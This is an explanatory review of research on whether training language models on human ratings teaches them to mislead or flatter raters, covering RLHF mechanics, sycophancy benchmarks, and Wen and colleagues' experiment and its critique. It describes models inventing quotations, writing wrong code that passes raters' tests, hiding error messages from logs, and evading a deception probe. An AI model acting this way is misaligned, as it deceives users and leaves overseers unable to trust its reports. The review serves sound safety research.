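# Evidence that language models trained on human feedback learn to mislead or please their raters

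## How training on human ratings could reward misleading answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people rate highly. Nobody can write a formula that defines a good answer to every request, but most people can compare two answers and pick the one they think is better. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal. Raters are sometimes wrong, and if they repeatedly make the same kind of mistake, training could reward answers that fit the mistake instead of answers that are true. Whether this happens in practice is a hard empirical question.

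### The training procedure

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described what became the classic method. The researchers started with OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, for about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy, the model that writes the answers, so that its answers got higher numbers from the reward model.

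The link between rankings and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in score into a probability of winning a comparison:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the score only to the extent that raters prefer true answers.

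In the final stage the policy does not chase the score without limit. It maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation, where a policy finds answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. A large β means a weak penalty and strong optimisation. (Their own paper uses the letter β for the size of the penalty, which is the inverse.) A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling: draw N answers from the starting model and keep the one with the highest score.

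This training recipe can make a model more truthful. On tasks where an answer should stick to a supplied text, the resulting model, InstructGPT, made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, although that difference reflects both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Their instructions put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled that data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model.

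### Correctness, approval and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The first is correctness, which in practice means the judgment of several experts with no time limit. The second is human approval, the judgment of individual raters who are short of time, overlook subtle errors and tend to like assertive or long answers. The third is the training reward, which comes from the reward model or some other automatic stand-in and is the only one of the three used to update the policy.

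Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task, and it does not always fool people. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model whose developers optimised it for ROUGE, an automatic score, and which then wrote barely readable summaries that any reader would reject. Reward hacking fools people only when they share the flaw in the training reward, and a reward model fitted to human choices is likely to have such flaws. If raters fall for confident rhetoric, the reward model will score rhetoric highly, the model being trained will produce more of it, and the rhetoric will then persuade the raters. Wen and colleagues call this outcome U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". They also point out that it is harder to reach than ordinary reward hacking, because the model being trained gets its feedback only from the reward model, and what exploits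 the reward model must also work on people.

### Why a reward model would learn raters' mistakes

Random rating errors do little lasting damage because they cancel out over enough comparisons. But in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best predictor of raters' choices must therefore predict these errors too, and will correctly give higher scores to the answers that cause them. More data and a better reward model do not remove the problem, because they only reproduce the raters' judgments more faithfully, mistakes included. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them, but the argument here requires only that errors with a pattern can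 be learned.

Few have disputed that smaller claim. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects anonymous comments from eight researchers. One mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, since a major hope is to build an oversight process that is smarter than the model and whose errors the model cannot easily exploit. Another accepted the statement but was unsure whether human feedback could correct itself where that matters most. So the dispute is about whether a model can find and exploit the errors. The answer probably depends on the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the danger lies in "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

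Ajeya Cotra had made a similar case in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials the child designs. Some candidates want to help. Others, whom Cotra calls Sycophants, will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and the child can't tell the two apart from these tests. Similarly, a financial-advice model that earns approval when customers seem to be making money might put their money into Ponzi schemes. Raters may later discover the deception and mark it down, but Cotra thinks it is unclear whether this would teach the model to stop deceiving them or to hide the deception better.

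According to Cotra, optimists think that if training rewards honest answers to questions people can check, the simplest thing for the model to learn may be honesty in general, including on questions nobody can check. This is a central point of disagreement, and the argument from predictable errors does not settle it, because that argument shows which behaviour the reward favours but doesn't establish which one the model will learn.

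### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they can't see part of the work, for example when an assistant runs commands or browses the web in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

In Lang and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages from the CUDA command, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the failure. A rater who leans towards the first explanation will prefer this log to one that shows an error, and training on that preference favours hiding errors. If the rater is suspicious enough, the incentive disappears. Lang and colleagues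 calculated the level of suspicion at which the assistant should stop hiding errors, and their simulation matched it.

With unlimited data, RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value, which is the average worth that raters infer from what they see. A policy's true value is the average worth of what it does. Apparent value minus true value equals the average amount by which raters overestimate the policy, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. If the selected policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best policy, this difference is larger for the selected policy. Raters must therefore overestimate the selected policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first effect deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification when it makes the work worse, as when a policy produces a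 long installation log that the user does not want but that proves the job got done.

"Deceptive" here means that a policy systematically causes false beliefs and scores better as a result; it does not imply intention. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The theorem does not estimate the size of the effect.

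### How optimisation amplifies a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) quantifies this effect for one kind of error, agreement with a user's false belief. The analysis starts from the exact solution to the penalised objective above. The best policy gives each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(β × reward), times a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In this idealised form, training only reweights answers that the starting model could already produce.

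When a prompt states something false, the possible answers either agree with the user or correct them. Shapira and colleagues proved that agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how often the starting model gives it.

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, β is 1, and agreeing answers score one point more than corrections. Each agreeing answer then carries a weight of e, about 2.72, against 1 for a correction, and the new rate of agreement is

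0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.54

If agreeing answers score one point less, their weight is 0.37 and their rate falls to about 14%. The same procedure makes the model more or less sycophantic, depending on whether the reward is higher or lower for agreeing answers.

One point is a large gap, since it corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer 73% of the time. But even a weak bias can have a large effect if optimisation is strong. If raters prefer agreement only 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2 points. The rate then rises to just 34% at β = 1, but to 54% at β = 5. Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect, except that it depends only on how the answers rank, not on the margins between their scores. If agreeing answers always score higher, however slightly, the best of four draws is an agreeing one unless all four are corrections, so the chance of selecting an agreeing answer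 is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

When the starting model hardly ever agrees with the false belief, there is little agreement to amplify. A one-point gap in score at β = 1 raises a 1% rate of agreement to less than 3%. But the exponential favours the highest-scoring answers, so under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with very high scores can raise the rate of agreement even when corrections score higher on average.

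Under weak optimisation, the comparison depends only on average scores, and in this case Shapira and colleagues could trace the lean towards agreement back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers get the higher average score if and only if the log-odds of a rater preferring agreement to correction are positive on average. Agreement can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against an outstanding tenth, it wins 54% of all comparisons, yet corrections have the higher average score.

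The same algebra shows that subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of agreeing answers can make the two averages equal. In the worked example, that amount is one point. This correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its faults. The proofs also assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has neither, so the theorems show that a pressure exists and its direction, but not how much it affects an actual model.

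### Pleasing a user and misleading a rater

Shapira and colleagues count any agreement with a false belief conveyed in the user's message as sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or resistance. Under both definitions, agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so a study that counts all agreement will overstate the problem.

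A rater may know that the user is mistaken and still choose the kinder reply, so sycophancy can be rewarded without anyone misjudging the answer. A faulty program that passes a quick check misleads the rater without flattering anyone. Both raise approval without raising correctness, but evidence that models learn one does not show that they learn the other.

It also matters who rates the answers. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts, so an answer that flattered the user usually did not flatter the rater. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such raters might still favour answers that agree with the user, either because agreement seems more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Based on the second reason, they conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, but they did not test this.

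When feedback comes from users, such as a thumbs-up in a chat product, the same person uses the model and rates it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that this feedback appeals to companies because it is free, tracks customer satisfaction, and lets a model adapt to each user. They also explain that it is a poor guide because users like validation and respond before the consequences of advice arrive. Users often cannot see what the model did on their behalf, and a few want harmful behaviour and deliberately reward it.

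### What the evidence has to establish

For training on ratings to produce a model that misleads people, four things must hold, and each could fail while the others are true.

1. Raters err systematically. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that one set of human comparisons somewhat favoured answers matching the user's beliefs, other things being equal, and favoured truthful answers as well, so the net direction on a given prompt is open.
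2. The reward model learns the error. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts containing a planted mistake.
3. Training makes the policy exploit the error. Showing this takes a comparison of the same model before and after the preference stage, because a model may have picked up the habit earlier, from its text data or from SFT.
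4. People are then fooled more often, meaning that they accept a larger share of the model's wrong answers as correct than they did before. A policy that exploits its reward model can still fail here, if people see through what the reward model missed.

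## What raters prefer, and whether this makes models sycophantic

It is fairly easy to test for sycophancy by telling a model what the user believes and checking whether its answer changes. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) includes well-known tests of this kind. Each question opens with a short biography. In one, a language-processing researcher named Mark defends research on interpreting AI models, then asks whether the model agrees that most such research is on the wrong track. The sycophantic answer is "disagree". Other questions cover politics and philosophy. Models trained by RLHF to be helpful tended to pick the option that matched the biography, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that larger models did so more often.

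These results do not show that ratings caused the echoing. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues also found sycophancy in base models, which had received no human feedback, but a 2023 replication by the blogger nostalgebraist did not find it in OpenAI's base models. A base model may also echo Mark simply because the most likely continuation of a text by Mark is something he would say.

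### Sycophancy in released assistants

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues tested five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) on more realistic requests. The assistants praised a poem, an argument or a maths solution more when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often went along with a user who credited it to someone else.

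All five models had been trained on human feedback, so these tests had no model without that training for comparison. The models are also old. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 newer ones about 3,300 messages designed to elicit agreement with false, distorted or contested claims. With no added information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers evidently get very different results, whatever preference training contributes.

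### What human comparisons reward

To find out what raters favour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature affects the rater's choice when the others stay fixed:

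P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The feature's weight is α, and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

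Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. But no feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24 points, close to the weak bias in the earlier worked example, which mattered mainly under strong optimisation. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the regression does not show which answer raters prefer when the user is wrong.

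Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the conflict directly by preparing three answers to each of 266 misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. Some of that margin may come from the reward model scoring detailed answers higher, since the bare corrections gave no details. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

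Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was hard because the crowdworkers could not look anything up and the sycophantic answers were highly selected. Sharma and colleagues had instructed a model to write such answers, drawn 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so those who chose the sycophantic answer were probably persuaded by it rather than flattered. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether non-experts can recognise a polished falsehood than of how often ordinary raters reward agreement.

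### What optimisation does with these preferences

Training with a reward model that sometimes scores sycophantic answers higher does not always make a model more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, choosing from more answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: deferring to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's misattribution of a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model came to repeat misattributions more often and give more biased feedback on users' arguments. It already did both when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it.

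In a variant, the same reward model scored conversations that each began with a request from the user for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling with this variant consistently gave less sycophantic answers, so Claude 2's reward model could distinguish truthful answers better than its ordinary scores suggested. On the hardest misconceptions, with 4,096 draws from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the ordinary reward model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred the truth still selected one about 25% of the time.

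For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of prompts, but the reward favoured correction on most. It favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged a first answer than when the user merely suggested a wrong one.

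Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N sampling to a model that had gone through SFT. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and fell on prompts where correction did. Selecting by score would partly explain this, but they had measured the averages on a different model's answers, so the prediction could have failed. They also found that a version of the SFT model trained further with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This is direct evidence that the preference stage can add sycophancy, at least in one model.

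### When agreement is warranted

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy in three datasets of human preference comparisons. They used a language model to judge first whether the user's claim was valid, and then where each answer fell on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 test items.

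Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for agreement that the grader considered inappropriate.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 | +2.3 |
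| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

Raters tended to prefer agreeable answers, but this preference was often strongest when the user was right. In all three datasets, the answers they preferred were also less likely than the rejected ones to disagree inappropriately. These results weaken the claim that people teach models to flatter because they want agreement regardless of the facts.

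The exception is large, though. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, the gap reached 23.4 points on invalid claims about morality or relationships. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. But HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests, has a larger overall gap than Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena contains more false claims than HH-RLHF and more users who signal that they do not want disagreement. A proper test of the conjecture would need to control for these differences.

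These gaps don't measure how much raters value agreement for its own sake because, unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, they don't adjust for other qualities of the answers. In Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so a better model could win for reasons unrelated to agreement.

Even if raters prefer agreeable answers mainly because users are mostly right, a reward model that cannot detect when a user is wrong may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three datasets, so how far it happens remains unknown.

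### Which training stage produces sycophancy

A more direct challenge to the usual explanation came from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They followed three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used three tests:

- SycEval challenges a model's answers to maths and medical questions, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of challenges that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
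- The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' biographies. Siding with the user half the time is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy in open-ended advice, such as validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise.

The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference alignment | Final |
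|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
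| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In every row, the SFT model's score was at least 92% of its score after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others, by 3.6 points on average, and left one unchanged. Across all nine, the average change was an increase of about 0.3 points. SFT, by contrast, raised social sycophancy by 27 to 35 points.

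The 92% figure sometimes understates the effect of the preference stage, because it counts everything the model did before that stage, including neutral behaviour. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference alignment, with 7.2 of those points coming from the preference stage. The averages also obscure some large changes, including opposite changes in different kinds of sycophancy. ELEPHANT includes Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference alignment increased the share of OLMo 3's answers that validated the poster from 74% to 88%, but cut the share that accepted the poster's framing from 88% to 71%.

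Late training stages other than preference alignment can matter too. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose another 11.7 points during its final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is built around tasks that a program can check.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, also found that base models can give way under pressure. They compared base and Instruct versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models on multiple-choice questions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model abandoned correct answers at least as often as the Instruct version. However, the pressure came mainly from panels of other AI models that argued for a wrong answer, and conforming to a panel is not quite the same as deferring to a user. The Instruct versions had also gone through SFT and RLHF, so SFT could have made them more resistant to pressure while RLHF made them less so.

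### How far the challenge reaches

Yang and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can become highly sycophantic before its own preference stage, but weaker evidence that human preferences are not to blame. The three models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Their preference stage also used direct preference optimisation or a related method, whereas Claude 2 and the model in Shapira and colleagues' stage comparison went through reinforcement learning, and some forms of sycophancy increased in both. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this difference to the algorithm alone.

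The origin of the SFT data is a more serious complication. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger AI models wrote a sizable portion of it, and those models had already gone through preference alignment. A small model trained to imitate their answers could inherit a habit that human ratings had helped create. Comparing the small model's training stages would then make SFT look like the source of the habit, even if it began with the larger models' raters.

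Yang and colleagues also tried to measure sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they calculated the average difference between its internal activations for the agreeing and disagreeing answers to 450 questions from Perez and colleagues' tests. This gave a direction in activation space, and they scored each training example by how far its activations pointed in that direction. SFT and preference examples had broadly similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets.

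This direction probably measures more than sycophancy. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring datasets are maths problems about invented people, such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson who weighs his cattle. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named individuals and cheerful words. Pushing OLMo 3's activations along its direction raised its sycophancy rating by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 26.5 for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3.

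Counting examples is also a poor way to compare the two stages, because in preference alignment the difference between the chosen and rejected answers matters most. By Yang and colleagues' own measure, the chosen answers were slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones for all three models, and the differences were statistically significant. If the measure is sound, the preference data did push the models towards sycophancy, though with little net effect on the benchmark scores.

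It is not clear that people made those choices. Yang and colleagues describe preference alignment in general as training on human-annotated pairs, but that does not establish who judged the pairs for these three models. One SmolLM3 preference dataset has two AI models of very different sizes in its name, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, which suggests that its makers treated the larger model's answer as the better one without asking a human rater. SmolLM3's preference data also derives from Tülu 3's, so the nine comparisons are not fully independent. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored the separate Stanford Human Preferences datasets and found them less sycophantic than either the SFT or the preference data, but that result depends on the same questionable direction.

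AI judges can also introduce a bias towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning against an AI judge, whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to favour agreement. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

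Neither of the two 2026 challenges therefore clearly tests whether training on human preferences makes models sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed human judgements but did not train models on them, while Yang and colleagues followed trained models whose preference data may not have come from human judges. A cleaner experiment would start from one SFT model whose training data contained no answers written by preference-trained models. It would then train some copies on human comparisons that lean towards agreement and others on human comparisons with that lean removed.

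## Wen et al.'s experiment with human judges, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested whether people believe a model's answers, which a sycophancy benchmark cannot show because it measures only whether the model agrees too readily. They trained models with RLHF, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training. If RLHF causes U-Sophistry, approval should rise more than correctness, and people should accept more of the wrong answers.

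In most earlier experiments, researchers had produced misleading behaviour on purpose. They had prompted a model to deceive, as in Sharma and colleagues' test with crowdworkers, trained it on harmful examples, or used a reward designed to be exploitable. Wen and colleagues call such behaviour I-Sophistry, where the I stands for "intended". In their paper, which appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, they presented their own result as the first to come from ordinary training. The dispute that followed is largely about how ordinary the training was.

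### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task, reading comprehension, used questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerns a passage of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Each problem comes with about 34 unit tests, which run the program on a given input and check the output. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

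The policies were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with about 7 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, each reinforcement learning run used one of three rewards. Two were reward models for reading. One was task-specific and imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was general and was trained on 38,716 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

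For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they built a simulated rater. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the simulated rater gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem and no reward otherwise. The correlation between its verdicts and those of the human evaluators was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans and 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness.

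Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programming answers. They had ten minutes per question and could write and run their own tests. These judges were probably better than a typical crowd, because Wen and colleagues had already dropped 10 of 45 reading candidates and 10 of 20 programming candidates, some for carelessness, blind agreement or cheating. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which model had written an answer and never saw the same question twice.

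### More approval without more correctness

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies respond to rewards, reports a 1.8-point fall in correctness for the general reward model. The table shows how the evaluators' judgement changed.

| Setting | Change in approval (points) | Share of all verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
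|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated rater | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so its increase after RLHF can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

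Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones do not explain the result. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The average increase was statistically significant in each setting, though only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. Evaluators did not try less hard with the RLHF model. Those in the reading task used their full three minutes with both models, and those in programming spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

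Evaluators also reported how confident they were. After the model went through RLHF, evaluators on the reading task accepted more of its wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase in wrong programs accepted was mostly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as probabilities, because they set the payments to discourage "unsure" verdicts. In programming, a verdict at 100% confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. A verdict at 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would expect $5 for reporting 100% confidence, $3 for reporting 75% and $2 for answering "unsure".

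### How the answers misled people

On the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence invented after RLHF was more convincing. One question asked about the effects of open-access publishing. The RLHF model defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Before RLHF, an argument might start in favor of one option and end in favor of the other, which exposed it as flawed. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and their reasoning errors were subtler.

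On programming problems, wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Wrong programs from the RLHF model could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though those tests were never used in training. In one example, the RLHF program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, yet only the RLHF program fooled the evaluator. The RLHF programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

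Wen and colleagues also trained models on the same tasks with rewards for true correctness, and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. In programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more persuasive.

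### A detector that stopped working

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. Earlier research at Anthropic tested one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to sabotage code when a trigger was present. The probe identified the model's flawed programs with a score of 99.3%, where chance is 50%. Wen and colleagues adapted and tuned the method, but it did little better than chance on their RLHF model. They concluded that unintended sophistry may be inherently different from the deliberately trained kind, and that a detector that works on one may not work on the other.

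Alternatively, the probe may never have detected deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that deception probes can respond to surface features that often accompany deception, such as villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary. The sleeper agent's trigger may have produced a distinctive feature of this kind. A model can also write a faulty program without representing it internally as faulty, so there may be nothing for a probe to find. The failure is a good reason not to rely on this probe, but weak evidence about how the RLHF model misleads people.

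### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argued that bugs in the training code could explain much of the effect in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll co-wrote the work by Williams and colleagues on user feedback. But they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the incentive is when companies train on the judgements of hired annotators.

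Chandna and colleagues had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback. Using the published code, they reproduced the basic pattern for the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues' published starting model already chose B on 88.5% of questions. Chandna and colleagues therefore inspected the code and found two problems with the reading task.

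First, the policy saw only the opening of each story, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the full and the shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o's answer was no. GPT-4o could answer more than 90% of the questions from the full stories, so its assessment is probably a reasonable guide.

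Second, the reward models received only the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, not the story. They could therefore score how good an argument sounded but couldn't check its quotations. A policy that rarely has enough information to find the right answer can then raise its reward mainly by producing better arguments for its guesses. One would expect this training to produce invented quotations like those that fooled evaluators. The evaluators did have the passage, but it was 5,000 tokens long, or nearly 4,000 words, which is too much to read carefully in three minutes.

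Chandna and colleagues write that the paper does not mention these features of the design, which is slightly too strong. An appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed that the table left the story out for brevity.

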